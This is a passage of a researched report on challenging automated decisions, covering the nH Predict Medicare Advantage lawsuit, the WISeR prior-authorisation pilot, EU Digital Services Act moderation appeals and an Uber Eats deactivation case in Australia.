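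The "90 per cent error rate" quoted in social media posts comes from the lawsuit, where it is the alleged share of appealed denials that were reversed. If only 0.2 per cent of denials were appealed, the error rate across all denials could be anywhere from about 0.2 per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) instead describes nH Predict as a support tool that helps staff and families plan for discharge, for example by arranging home care or ordering safety equipment. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, physical therapists and other licensed professionals, deal with the patients and facilities, and they can approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator can't establish that the care is medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 doctors, whom naviHealth calls medical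 directors. Only these doctors can deny coverage, and the company says they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

Even by the company's own account, the software has some influence. Coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs to be in the facility, although they can choose other dates. Suppose two women are recovering equally slowly from the same hip operation, and the software predicts 14 days for one and 24 for the other. A coordinator who follows the predictions reviews the first woman's case ten days earlier, and a doctor who has seen neither prediction may then end her coverage while the second woman's continues. The lawsuit might reveal whether this happens often and whether coordinators felt pressure to refer patients who had passed their predicted date.

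*Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (The Minnesota Star Tribune, 2025) reports that Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two contract claims that survived depend on UnitedHealth's promise in its insurance documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. The court won't decide whether any particular patient needed more care, so UnitedHealth could lose even if all of its denials were medically sound, or win even if many of them were mistaken.

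The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued by a magistrate judge in March, requires UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also produce records from its internal AI Review Board and documents on the savings it expected from buying naviHealth and on how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined its coordinators. The order covers documents going back to 2017, before UnitedHealth used the tool, so the plaintiffs can compare practices before and after.

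UnitedHealth does not have to produce the tool's data, rules or source code, or the medical guidelines behind it, because the judge was not persuaded that they are relevant to the contract claims. The plaintiffs can therefore investigate how staff used the predictions but probably not whether the predictions were accurate. The judge also cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had more than doubled once it began using the contractor naviHealth and the nH Predict software in 2019. Because UnitedHealth began using both at once, it is unclear which was responsible for the increase.

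As of December 2026, no court has decided whether nH Predict determined anyone's coverage. In May, Elkins (2026) set the timetable in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*. The plaintiffs have until 31 December to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of the whole group, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. The plaintiffs say they overpaid premiums for insurance that did not include the promised review by professionals. In August, UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the "filed-rate doctrine", which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave to Amend Pleading* (2026) that the company was more than a year too late.

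A lawsuit this long is a poor remedy for people in their eighties and nineties. Several of the plaintiffs were estates of people who had died before the case began, and in July the lawyers filed *Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties* (2026) to replace another plaintiff, William Hull, with the executors of his estate.

### WISeR: prior authorisation comes to traditional Medicare

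Traditional Medicare has rarely required prior authorisation. In January 2026 CMS began testing it in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington through the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, which should run until the end of 2031. The model covers more than a dozen treatments that CMS considers prone to fraud or waste, including epidural steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds.

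CMS has some reason for concern about spending on skin substitutes. The health department's inspector general warned in September 2025 that it had risen by nearly 700 per cent in two years, according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* reports, using KFF's figures, that skin substitutes made up $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion that traditional Medicare spent in 2024 on the services WISeR covers.

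A different technology company handles the requests in each state, using AI to check the patient's documents against Medicare's existing coverage rules. The doctor should normally have an answer within three days. A refusal has to specify what was missing, and the doctor can resubmit as often as she likes and ask to discuss the case with a clinician, according to Mondaq's *Medicare Launches Prior Authorization Pilot For Select Services In Six States*. She can also treat the patient without requesting approval first, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays, and she may not be paid.

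The companies earn a share of what Becker's Hospital Review's *Democrats ramp up efforts to repeal Medicare prior authorization pilot* calls "averted expenditures", so they earn more when Medicare pays for less. CMS tries to offset this with audits and financial penalties, and it can remove a company from the programme for inappropriate denials. HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews, Oklahomans worry they’ll lose* (2026) reports that high appeal rates can also lead to a penalty.

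Whether penalties work depends on how many wrong refusals are discovered. In a hypothetical example, a company keeps 10 per cent of the saving when it refuses a $5,000 procedure, so an undiscovered wrong refusal earns it $500. If one in ten is discovered, the company gains an average of $450 per wrong refusal before penalties, so the penalty for each discovered one must exceed $4,500 to make wrong refusals unprofitable. If half are discovered, the penalty only has to exceed $500.

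Penalising high appeal rates is an even weaker safeguard, because a company can keep appeals down by making them slow and tiring as well as by deciding correctly. The appeal rate may also leave out wrong denials that doctors get reversed by resubmitting the request.

The other safeguard is that a licensed clinician must agree to every refusal. National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026) describes this as a second opinion on the AI's assessment. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, doubts that it protects patients unless the clinicians have enough time and authority to disagree. Critics also point to automation bias. CMS's rule does not specify how long a clinician spends on each case.

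Cohere Health, which handles requests in Texas, says its technology only automates approvals and is never used to deny care. Federal and company officials there estimated that 62 per cent of requests were approved at the first attempt, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. Software that can only approve requests still sorts them, and clinicians may be influenced by knowing that it did not approve the ones they receive. naviHealth's care coordinators, who can approve but not deny, sort cases in a similar way. An operator could measure the software's influence on clinicians by sending them some requests that it would have approved, without telling them which.

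### Delays and the regulator's response

In the program's first months, some patients had treatment delayed or refused. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, had driven two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every quarter for a spinal injection. In February he learned on arrival that he now needed approval, and he ended up spending ten hours on the road for one injection. *New Medicare program using AI leaves WA patients in pain* (Fu) describes Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle who can barely walk 100 yards. One part of his back treatment was refused, which in effect blocked the whole procedure. Another patient needed more than two months to get a mistaken refusal overturned.

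About six months after the launch, CMS ordered Virtix Health, the contractor for Washington state, to submit a plan for correcting its failure to review requests on time, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*. Records that EFF obtained by suing CMS show that the agency had already sent requests for information or for corrective action plans to at least four of the six contractors within the first three months, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*.

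Those requests described late responses, technical failures and poor communication with doctors. CMS can find such problems in a log because every request is dated. A clinician would have to reread Magnuson's file to find out whether a company wrongly refused his treatment. CMS plans audits but has not published an error rate for the refusals.

### Fewer treatments, for unknown reasons

The first independent measurement of WISeR's effects appeared in the medical journal JAMA in October 2026. Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University used a database of more than 310 million patient records to compare the change in the six states, from 2024 and 2025 to the first half of 2026, with the change in the rest of the country. This comparison removes the effect of nationwide trends, such as a general decline in back injections.

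Epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0 per cent in the WISeR states relative to the others, and the remaining services on the list fell by 19.5 per cent, according to HealthDay (2026). Money Talks News' *Medicare Made Doctors Ask an AI Gatekeeper First* reports no real drop in services that CMS had planned to include but then left out, so it is fairly likely that the approval requirement caused the falls.

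Injections were down about 21 per cent in the first three months but only 9 per cent in the next three. Doctors may have learned what the companies wanted, or patients who were refused or delayed in winter may have had their injection in spring. The other services recovered much less. They were down 21 per cent at first and still down 18 per cent in the next three months, so delay alone is a less convincing explanation for them.

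Neprash said the key question they can't yet answer is "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary". The 15 per cent fall could mean that doctors gave fewer injections to people who didn't benefit, as CMS would hope, or that a tiresome form put off patients like Curry. Researchers could use the records to help separate these explanations by following the patients who went without and checking whether they had more emergency visits, opioid prescriptions or operations than similar patients in other states.

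We can't answer the question from appeals either, because some of the missing treatments probably never reached a reviewer. A doctor who expects a refusal, or who can't spare the staff to fill in the forms, may stop offering the injection. Her patient then has no denial to appeal and is counted in neither the denial rate nor the appeal rate.

Attempts to stop WISeR have so far failed. A House committee voted in June 2026 to cut off its funding, but a bid by Senate Democrats to end the programme lost in a party-line vote that summer. According to the documents that EFF obtained, CMS plans to add more services and to exempt doctors with a good record of following the rules. If CMS judges that record by how many of a doctor's requests the companies approve, doctors whose requests were wrongly refused will find it harder to qualify.

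## Social media moderation in Europe: complaint handling on a very large scale

TikTok removed about 104 million posts in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1 per cent of them without prior human review, according to Social Media Today. Medicare Advantage insurers made half that many prior authorisation decisions in a full year. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, allows platforms to remove posts without prior human review, but requires them to give users reasons for a decision and several ways to challenge it.

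Much of the software consists of trained classifiers, which estimate the probability that a post breaks a certain rule. Platforms typically remove posts above a threshold and send less certain ones to staff. They also use rule-based matching systems. Once staff have banned an image, the system stores a digital fingerprint of it and removes every copy it finds.

### From removal to outside review

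Suppose a farmer posts a photo of her oyster mushrooms and a classifier removes it as an advertisement for drugs. Under Article 17 of the DSA, the platform must send her a statement of reasons that gives the rule and facts it relied on, whether software made the decision, and how to challenge it.

The platform also sends a copy, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. Researchers can count the decisions there by platform, type of rule and degree of automation. But the database doesn't contain the posts, so nobody can use it to check whether the mushroom photo broke a rule. In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99 per cent of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms and conditions rather than the law, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

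Article 20 gives the farmer at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise complaint handling, and the platform may not decide complaints by automated means alone. In October 2025, however, the Commission provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram users could not explain why they were appealing or attach evidence, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. The farmer could appeal but could not write "these are oyster mushrooms", so the reviewer would have seen much the same evidence as the classifier.

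Meta, which owns both platforms, has agreed to add a text box and let users attach up to three files. The Commission made the commitments binding on 30 November 2026 and gave Meta four months to carry them out.

Under Article 21, the farmer can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. She pays nothing or a nominal fee, and the platform pays the body's fees if it loses. The platform must engage in good faith, but the ruling does not bind it, and she can still go to court.

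### Reversals and the argument from volume

Users have challenged 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems since the DSA took effect, and the platforms reversed 30 per cent of them, or almost 50 million. According to a fact sheet published by the Danish Parliament, EU users challenged more than 16 million removals by Meta and TikTok combined in the second half of 2024, and the companies restored the content in almost 35 per cent of cases.

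As with Medicare denials, these rates cover only the decisions that somebody challenged. They also depend on how carefully the platform reviews its own decisions, since a platform that rejected every complaint without reading it would have a reversal rate of zero.

Platforms argue that some error is unavoidable at this speed and volume. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* states that removals made up less than 1 per cent of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content produced on Facebook and Instagram in three months. If Meta removed half a per cent of 200 billion posts, and 99 per cent of those removals were right, it would still have removed 10 million posts by mistake. Having a human check each post before removal would also leave scams and threats online during the hours when they do the most harm.

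The number of complaints is a good argument for letting software make the first decision, but it doesn't excuse a poor review afterwards. At two minutes each, 165 million complaints would take 5.5 million hours, or about 1,700 full-time staff over two years for all the platforms combined. Drecksler (2026) reports that Meta alone has about 5,900 moderators for the EU, down from about 7,700 in March, as it shifts the work to AI. TikTok has also cut its moderation workforce since October 2024, when it reported 6,354 people. Its removals rose steeply over the same period, as TikTok (2025) reported only 27.8 million for the first half of 2025, though new EU reporting templates may account for part of that rise.

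With 104 million removals, each percentage point of error in the automated ones means nearly a million posts wrongly removed in six months.

### Appeals Centre Europe and its default rulings

Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, is one of the outside bodies that hear disputes under Article 21. It started in November 2024 with a grant from the trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board, a panel that reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions. It covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and a few other platforms, and checks whether the platform followed its own rules, taking human rights into account.

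Reviewers at the Appeals Centre need to see the post to examine a dispute about it. If the platform doesn't send the post within 30 days, the Appeals Centre may make a default ruling in the user's favour without examining the case. If the post is still online, reviewers can use the link instead.

RTÉ reports that more than three-quarters of the first 1,500 or so rulings went against the platforms, but that around two-thirds of the rulings against them were made by default. Out of every 100 rulings, roughly 50 went against the platform by default, 25 went against it after a review and 25 went in its favour. When reviewers had seen the content, they disagreed with the platform only about half the time.

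The next two reports, Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) and *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026), cover overlapping years. For the newer one, the table also uses figures from The Journal's *Social media platforms failing to remove reported fraud content*.

| Share of all rulings | Nov 2024 – Aug 2025 | Apr 2025 – Mar 2026 | Oct 2025 – Sept 2026 |
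|---|---|---|---|
| Against the platform, after review | about 25% | 17% | 22% |
| For the platform, after review | about 25% | 12% | 8% |
| Against the platform, by default | about 50% | 72% | 59% |
| For the platform, dispute outside Article 21 | – | – | 12% |
| **Overturn rate in reviewed cases** | **about half** | **59%** | **74%** |

In the year to September 2026 the Appeals Centre reviewed nearly 5,000 cases and made about 10,000 default rulings, in which the platform had not sent the disputed post. The platforms were wrong in 25 to 91 per cent of these 15,000 disputes, depending on how many of the default cases they got wrong. Narrowing that range would require the missing posts, which the platforms can choose not to send.

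The rise from 59 to 74 per cent in the rate at which reviewers disagreed with the platforms doesn't prove that moderation got worse. New kinds of dispute explain a little of the rise. Reviewers disagreed in 86 per cent of about 1,000 cases of suspected scams left online, and without those cases the rate would be about 71 per cent. Organisations that campaign against hate speech also submit many disputes, and they presumably choose clear violations.

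YouTube's 93 per cent overturn rate must be based almost entirely on posts that YouTube had left online, so it provides very little evidence about the posts YouTube removed. The Appeals Centre asked Google, which owns YouTube, for more than 850 items that were no longer public, and Google sent only two.

### Why platforms don't send the content

YouTube said in 2025 that the Appeals Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing users' data, and that YouTube had its own appeals system, according to The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*. Privacy is a reasonable concern when a company has to send users' deleted posts to a third party, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Google still sent almost nothing after the two sides signed a data-sharing agreement.

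Platforms also dispute what Article 21 covers. YouTube maintains that comments fall outside the DSA, and some platforms say the same of suspensions for repeatedly sharing content that may break the rules. The Appeals Centre rejects both arguments. However, in about 1,950 rulings in the latest period, it accepted, after hearing from the platform, that a dispute was outside Article 21.

The fee rules may also give platforms a reason to distrust outside bodies. Users pay little or nothing and platforms pay when they lose, so a body that competes for disputes benefits from a reputation for siding with users. The Appeals Centre's reviewed cases don't suggest that it simply sides with them. For example, it upheld 69 per cent of platforms' decisions to leave up posts reported as misinformation, and all 19 on restricted goods.

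### Suspended accounts

People whose accounts are suspended can lose customers, photos and contacts. In October 2026 Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement against Donald Trump, and then apologised. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Metas Willkür unterworfen* that Meta has suspended other organisations and individuals without a clear reason, and that critics see censorship because many of the accounts are queer or progressive. The Appeals Centre also found that Instagram had banned an Italian shop under its counterfeit rules, although the shop appeared to be genuine and to sell authentic goods.

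Such cases prove that wrongful suspensions happen but not how often, and the dispute statistics are nearly useless for estimating the rate. By March 2026 the Appeals Centre had received more than 14,000 requests about suspended accounts. More than 5,000 were within its scope, but platforms had sent the content in fewer than 150 of those cases. Meta had sent it in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 cases.

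The Appeals Centre's other figures imply, by subtraction, that about 5,000 account disputes ended in default rulings for users, who therefore won roughly 98 per cent of all account disputes. When reviewers could see the content, they sided with the user only 35 per cent of the time, the lowest rate for any type of dispute. The few cases that platforms sent may have been the ones they were most confident about, so the rate could be higher if reviewers saw the content in every account dispute.

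Sometimes a platform may have no single post to send that led to a suspension. The Appeals Centre asks for the last post that supposedly broke the rules, but most of the accounts in its scope had been suspended under account policies. A classifier could have flagged such an account as fake because of how its owner signed up or how many strangers they messaged. A reviewer would need the account's activity log to check that decision. Platforms have told the Appeals Centre that they cannot locate the content, or have sent the profile description, which is of little use.

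A default ruling gives the account's owner no evidence that the platform was wrong, and the platform does not have to restore the account. The Appeals Centre also doesn't handle allegations involving child sexual abuse material, hacked accounts or impersonation, so people wrongly accused of some of the worst offences have to seek a remedy elsewhere.

Some users get a remedy. TikTok suspended a Romanian user for hate speech. Reviewers at the Appeals Centre found that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group, and TikTok told the Centre that it had carried out the ruling. But the Appeals Centre took an average of 65 days to issue a ruling in the year to March 2026. It has since cut its turnaround time by about two weeks, which still leaves a long wait for a shop that sells through Instagram.

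### Errors that produce no complaint

Platforms rejected about 115 million of the 165 million internal complaints. The Appeals Centre has received about 65,000 disputes since it opened. Even if all of them followed rejected complaints, that would be about one dispute for every 1,800 rejections. Other outside bodies also handle disputes, but many users probably don't know any of these bodies exist. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025) says platforms were keeping them "Europe's best-kept secret", although the DSA requires platforms to tell users about them.

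A harmful post that stays online is even less likely to lead to a complaint, since the person who posted it is satisfied. Under the DSA, someone else can challenge the decision to leave it up, but only if they have seen the post and reported it. In the year to March 2026, the Appeals Centre's reviewers disagreed with the platform in 63 per cent of such cases and in 70 per cent of those involving hate speech. The Slovak group digiQ won 84 per cent of its reviewed disputes, which were mostly about hate speech in Slovak that automated filters had missed or platforms had never assessed.

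When digiQ and two similar groups won disputes, platforms rarely removed the posts. The Appeals Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 rulings on the groups' disputes and knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out. In the other cases, the platforms rejected the ruling or didn't respond.

A platform can also improve its complaint statistics by moderating less. The Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* cites an analysis by Digitalt Ansvar, which found that Meta cut content moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74 per cent during 2025. Meta says it wants to make fewer mistakes and allow more speech. Fewer removals mean fewer wrongful removals and fewer complaints about them, but if more harmful posts stay up as a result, this may barely show up in the complaint figures.

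Users' reports of terrorist content on Instagram rose by almost 38 per cent between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, according to Drecksler. This could mean that more of this content is staying online, but the reports are unverified, and every major category of reports on Facebook fell by at least 10 per cent. Having people check a random sample of posts that stayed online would give a better measure.

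### Whether a reversal changes the classifier

If the farmer wins, Article 20 obliges the platform to restore her photo, but not to change the classifier. Platforms must publish how many decisions they reverse and an estimate of their automated moderation's error rate, but the DSA doesn't require them to report whether they used the reversals to retrain their systems. The largest platforms must also reduce "systemic risks", and the law lists carrying out the rulings of outside bodies as one way to do it. That could prompt a wider correction, but the Appeals Centre rules only on individual disputes. It has separately given the Commission examples that point to recurring failures.

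There is little public evidence that platforms feed appeals back into their classifiers. Meta attributes its recent fall in mistakes to a more targeted use of automated systems. This changes where Meta uses the software, and it would reduce errors even if no one had complained.

An older case, involving a matching system, gives clearer evidence of a failure. In 2022 the Oversight Board ruled on a cartoon that criticised police violence in Colombia. Meta had wrongly added the image to its bank of banned content, and the system then removed copies wherever it found them. Meta's staff sided with 98 per cent of the 215 users who appealed, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank, and the system kept removing it, until the Board took up the case.

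Correcting a matching system is easy in principle, because staff can delete the entry and restore every copy. A classifier has no single entry to delete, so the platform has to add the mushroom photo to the training data with the label "allowed", along with enough similar photos to make a difference, and then retrain the model or raise its threshold for removing posts.

Using only successful complaints to correct a classifier's training data would create a new bias. Suppose a classifier removes 10,000 posts in Spanish and 10,000 in Slovak, and 1,000 of each are mistakes. Users successfully challenge 40 per cent of the Spanish mistakes and 5 per cent of the Slovak ones. The platform corrects those 400 Spanish and 50 Slovak labels, then trains the next version on data that still contains 600 Spanish mistakes and 950 Slovak ones.

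| | Spanish | Slovak |
|---|---|---|
| Posts still labelled as violations | 9,600 | 9,950 |
| Of these, wrongly labelled | 600 | 950 |
| Share wrong | 6.3% | 9.5% |

The old classifier was equally accurate in both languages, but the new one will learn more of the old mistakes in Slovak. Scammers could also complain in large numbers, hoping that careless reviewers will restore enough of their posts to teach the classifier that such posts are harmless. A platform can avoid both problems by having people label a random sample of removed and remaining posts in each language, and using complaints mainly to find where to look.

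The farmer can run a crude test herself. If the platform restores her photo but then removes the next one she posts of the same mushrooms, it has probably not used the reversal to correct the classifier.

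## Uber Eats in Australia: reversing an automated account closure

In July 2025, Uber Eats closed the account of Umair Ayyub, a delivery worker in Canberra, because too few customers and merchants had given him a thumbs-up. The company's rule-based system calculated a percentage and sent messages when it fell below a fixed threshold. In April 2026, Australia's workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, ordered the company to take him back. He had waited nine months, unable to earn anything from the app while his account was closed.

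### How the rating worked

Ayyub had worked through Uber since September 2018. He carried passengers on more than 18,000 trips and then made 5,856 deliveries with no recorded complaint about a defective order, according to HCAMag's *Uber Eats ordered to reinstate driver as automated dismissal fails Fair Work*. In late 2024 Uber Eats introduced a minimum satisfaction rating of 85 per cent but did not tell Ayyub until 21 February 2025. Software then sent him warnings and later a preliminary deactivation notice, which tells a worker that the company is considering closing the account. The Commission found that no human took part in any decision up to and including that notice.

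Of Ayyub's last 100 rated trips before the notice, 20 had a thumbs-down. Nine of these had no explanation. In another, a merchant complained that he had no delivery bag, but Ayyub gave unchallenged evidence that he always used one.

Only 7.2 per cent of deliveries received any rating. At that rate, 100 rated trips represent about 1,400 deliveries, and the 20 bad ratings came from about 1.4 per cent of them. Nobody knows what the other 1,300 customers thought. People with a complaint may well be more likely to leave a rating, in which case his 80 per cent rating understates how satisfied his customers were.

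Chance also matters with so few ratings. Uber Eats separately required 85 per cent across a courier's last ten rated trips, which in practice means nine out of ten. In Launceston, a city in Tasmania, drivers averaged 92 per cent, according to Pulse Tasmania's *Launceston Uber Eats driver with low ratings loses bid to be reinstated*. If each rating is independent, a courier with a true rate of 92 per cent gets at least nine out of ten with probability

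$$0.92^{10} + 10 \times 0.92^{9} \times 0.08 \approx 0.81$$

An average Launceston driver would therefore fail about one such test in five.

The other measure was a running total, which is less noisy but recovers slowly. Ayyub's rating after his final warning was 85.7 per cent, but earlier ratings kept his overall score below the threshold. A courier with 80 thumbs-up out of 100 needs 34 more in a row to reach 85 per cent, which would take about 470 deliveries if customers rate 7.2 per cent of them. Uber Eats never told its couriers how it combined the two measures, so they could not have calculated how many deliveries they needed.

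### A human review limited to five matters

A review team in the Philippines or India assessed Ayyub's reply to the preliminary notice. He had written about parking and traffic in Canberra and the difficulty of delivering to apartment buildings. The reviewers could consider only five prescribed matters, and none of his explanations fell within them. Like the delegates in Australian aged care, they could confirm the result but could do little about a flaw in the rule that produced it.

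Uber's *Driver access to the platform* (2023), a set of slides for an American audience, describes human reviewers as "an extra layer of protection" on top of the company's algorithms. People did review Ayyub's account, but they could not use the facts that might have changed their minds.

Uber Eats decided to close the account on 3 June 2025 and sent the final notice on 8 July, 35 days later. HCAMag's report includes no explanation from the company for the delay. The Commission's appeal bench found the delay too long, particularly since the automated system had acted so quickly at every earlier stage.

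### The Deactivation Code

For years, Australian gig workers had to prove they were employees before they could challenge a dismissal. SBS's *Uber Eats driver fights back over sacking for poor rating* describes an earlier driver, Amita Gupta, whose rating also fell below 85 per cent. The Commission first rejected her claim, and her union planned to argue on appeal that Uber Eats workers are employees. A 2024 law removed this obstacle by protecting "employee-like" workers from unfair deactivation (the closure or restriction of their accounts).

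The procedure is in the Australian Government's *Fair Work (Digital Labour Platform Deactivation Code) Instrument 2024* (2024), which took effect on 25 February 2025, four days after Ayyub learned of the threshold. In a case about poor performance, the platform normally has to take these steps:

1. It warns the worker in writing, gives the reason and allows a reasonable time to fix the problem. The warning must mention that a union delegate or employee can help.
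2. If the problem continues, it sends a preliminary notice with enough detail for a reasonable person to understand the reason. The worker can respond and ask to discuss the matter with a representative of the company.
3. A human representative considers the response, and the company makes any further inquiries that are reasonably warranted.
4. The company may close the account only if it has a valid reason and believes on reasonable grounds that the reason is established.
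5. It tells the worker its decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

Failing to meet a company's quality standard can be a valid reason for closing a worker's account, but only if the standard is reasonable and the worker knows about it.

### The first ruling and the appeal

Deputy President Dean initially ruled against Ayyub on 15 January 2026. Two earlier Commission decisions had also found the 85 per cent threshold reasonable. In the Launceston case, the Commission found that Uber had followed the proper process with a driver whose ratings ranged from 64 to 76 per cent. A driver that far below the local average would probably have failed under any sensible way of counting ratings, so his case did not test Uber's method.

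The Full Bench, a three-member appeal panel, examined how Uber Eats had applied the threshold and ruled for Ayyub on 10 April 2026. An 85 per cent threshold might be reasonable in itself, but Uber Eats had judged couriers partly on ratings from before they knew about the threshold, using a method it had not disclosed. The warnings also told Ayyub that he could get help from "a person" without mentioning the union.

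The bench's finding on human judgement is likely to affect more companies. The Code expressly mentions a human only at the stage of considering the worker's response, but the bench read its language as requiring someone to weigh the relevant considerations, "a judgment which would need to be made by a human actor". Software may still count ratings and flag an account, but a reviewer whose instructions exclude most of what the worker says isn't weighing those considerations. Ittimani (2026) reports in *Deactivated Uber drivers allege reliance on automated system leads to unfair decision-making* that the bench called Uber Eats' approach "illogical and arbitrary".

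The drivers in the two earlier threshold cases represented themselves, while Ayyub had the Transport Workers' Union (TWU) and a barrister, who raised points that nobody had argued before. Unions may also choose stronger cases, so his result can't be credited entirely to representation. A chatbot did not provide equivalent help to another driver, whom Uber removed after several passenger complaints. HeadTopics' *Judge Orders Uber Driver to Pay Costs After AI-Generated Appeal Dismissed* reports that he lost before the Commission, the Full Bench and the Federal Court, where the judge attributed his "quasi-legal nonsense" to a language model. In that case the Commission found that Uber had complied with the Code.

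### What the reversal could restore

The Full Bench ordered Uber Eats to reopen Ayyub's account. It also found an order for lost pay appropriate and told the two sides to confer on the amount. His lost pay is harder to calculate than a salaried worker's because his hours and number of orders varied from week to week.

The Code requires a platform that reopens an account to restore the worker's earlier access, including access to data about past work, and a status or ranking no lower than before. It doesn't require the platform to delete the ratings that led to the closure. If Uber Eats restored Ayyub's record as it stood, he would return with a score below the threshold. A useful reversal would also have to reset the count or stop relying on the ratings that the bench found unfair.

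The law bars the Commission from ordering compensation in these cases, according to HCAMag's *Uber driver's unfair deactivation claim proceeds despite reactivation to platform*. The Commission can order lost pay, but only after ordering reactivation. A worker who borrowed money at high interest or sold his car during the months without work would have to bear those losses himself.

Passengers assaulted another driver, Mohammad Hotak, in April 2025 after he told them to stop using drugs in his car, then falsely accused him of threatening them. He lost access for two months, a serious loss for someone who worked up to seventy hours a week to support his family, according to *Uber ordered to pay lost wages in first-ever unfair deactivation case*, from the ACTU, Australia's main union federation. Uber reopened his account after he went to the Commission, then tried to argue that there was nothing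 left to order.

The Full Bench rejected the argument in September 2025. It reasoned that a platform could otherwise reactivate workers at any point in a case and "deny meaningful redress for unfair deactivation" (quoted in TWU, *Fair Work Commission Orders Lost Pay in Landmark Victory*, 2025).

A company can still keep its process from scrutiny by conceding a case. When another courier, Tanzeel Ur Rehman, applied in December 2025, Uber Eats did not contest that the closure was unfair, according to the Fair Work Commission. The company reopened his account seven weeks later, leaving lost pay as the main dispute. If it had done the same for Ayyub, the bench might never have examined the list of five matters.

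### Whether other couriers benefit

The order covers one account and doesn't require Uber Eats to change its threshold, rewrite the reviewers' instructions or reopen other accounts closed in the same way. But members of the Commission generally follow Full Bench rulings, so the company would probably lose the next case about the same process. The more couriers who bring cases, the stronger its reason to change the process.

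Ittimani reports only dozens of claims since the law passed, although Uber has tens of thousands of Australian drivers. Workers must normally apply within 21 days, so a courier whom the same software flagged in mid-2025 and who did not apply in time could not rely on a ruling from April 2026.

Workers can apply only if they have worked regularly for at least six months. An average of 60 paid hours a month or three days a week is enough, but waiting time between orders doesn't count towards the hours. The Commission dismissed the claim of one Uber Eats courier, Kutay Dugan, because he did not meet the six-month test, according to HCAMag's *Fair Work rejects Uber Eats driver’s unfair deactivation claim*.

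The law also covers only platforms whose technology allocates the work. Business Chamber Queensland's *The human touch* (2026) describes a transcriber who lost her case because the company's staff assigned jobs by hand. Human involvement in allocating jobs can therefore leave a worker without this protection, even if her contract was ended unfairly.

Rulings since April don't show whether Uber has changed its process, because they may concern accounts it closed earlier. In May 2026 the Commission found that Uber's notices to a driver accused of dangerous driving and inappropriate behaviour were too vague to answer. When he asked for more information, Uber's chatbot sent "nonsensical" replies, according to Information Age's *Uber ordered to reinstate driver accused of dangerous driving*. Uber had closed his account in mid-2025, before the Ayyub ruling.

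### Safety, fraud and the need to act fast

A courier's low rating is rarely an emergency, and Uber Eats' five-week delay suggests that it didn't treat Ayyub's as one. The company's interest in removing poorly performing couriers is commercial. Since January 2025, Seattle has banned account closures based solely on customer ratings. Uber complains that the rule keeps problematic couriers on the platform longer and has affected thousands of orders, according to Legal Newsline.

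Dangerous driving, assault and stolen accounts are different, because someone could be injured or robbed during a delay. In September 2026 Uber was appealing against an order to reinstate a driver whom three passengers had accused of speeding. One of them said he was also texting and watching YouTube. *Uber claims gig worker laws are jeopardising passenger safety* (So, 2026) reports that Uber's records showed him driving at 89 km/h in a 40 km/h zone.

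The driver denied the complaints and cited a spotless record over 6,000 trips. The commissioner would not accept Uber's speed figures without adequate raw data, and noted that Uber had given the driver too little detail to respond. Better records might have settled the case either way. The Code lets the company decide which records it needs to demonstrate compliance.

Uber argues that the Commission now expects it to prove misconduct, when the Code asks only for a belief on reasonable grounds. The Code gives this argument some support, because it allows passenger complaints to count as reasonable grounds for skipping the warning stage and treats a serious complaint as established if the worker doesn't provide adequate information in reply. But a worker can provide that information only if the notice says what they allegedly did and when. Uber sometimes doesn't ask complainants for more evidence,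 to avoid retraumatising them, and the Code already allows it to withhold information that could endanger someone.

A June 2026 amendment lets platforms put sexual harassment allegations to the worker in general terms, according to HeadTopics' *Uber appeals against order to reinstate driver after 16 misconduct allegations*. This protects complainants but makes it harder for a wrongly accused driver to find dashcam footage that would clear him.

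### Suspension pending review

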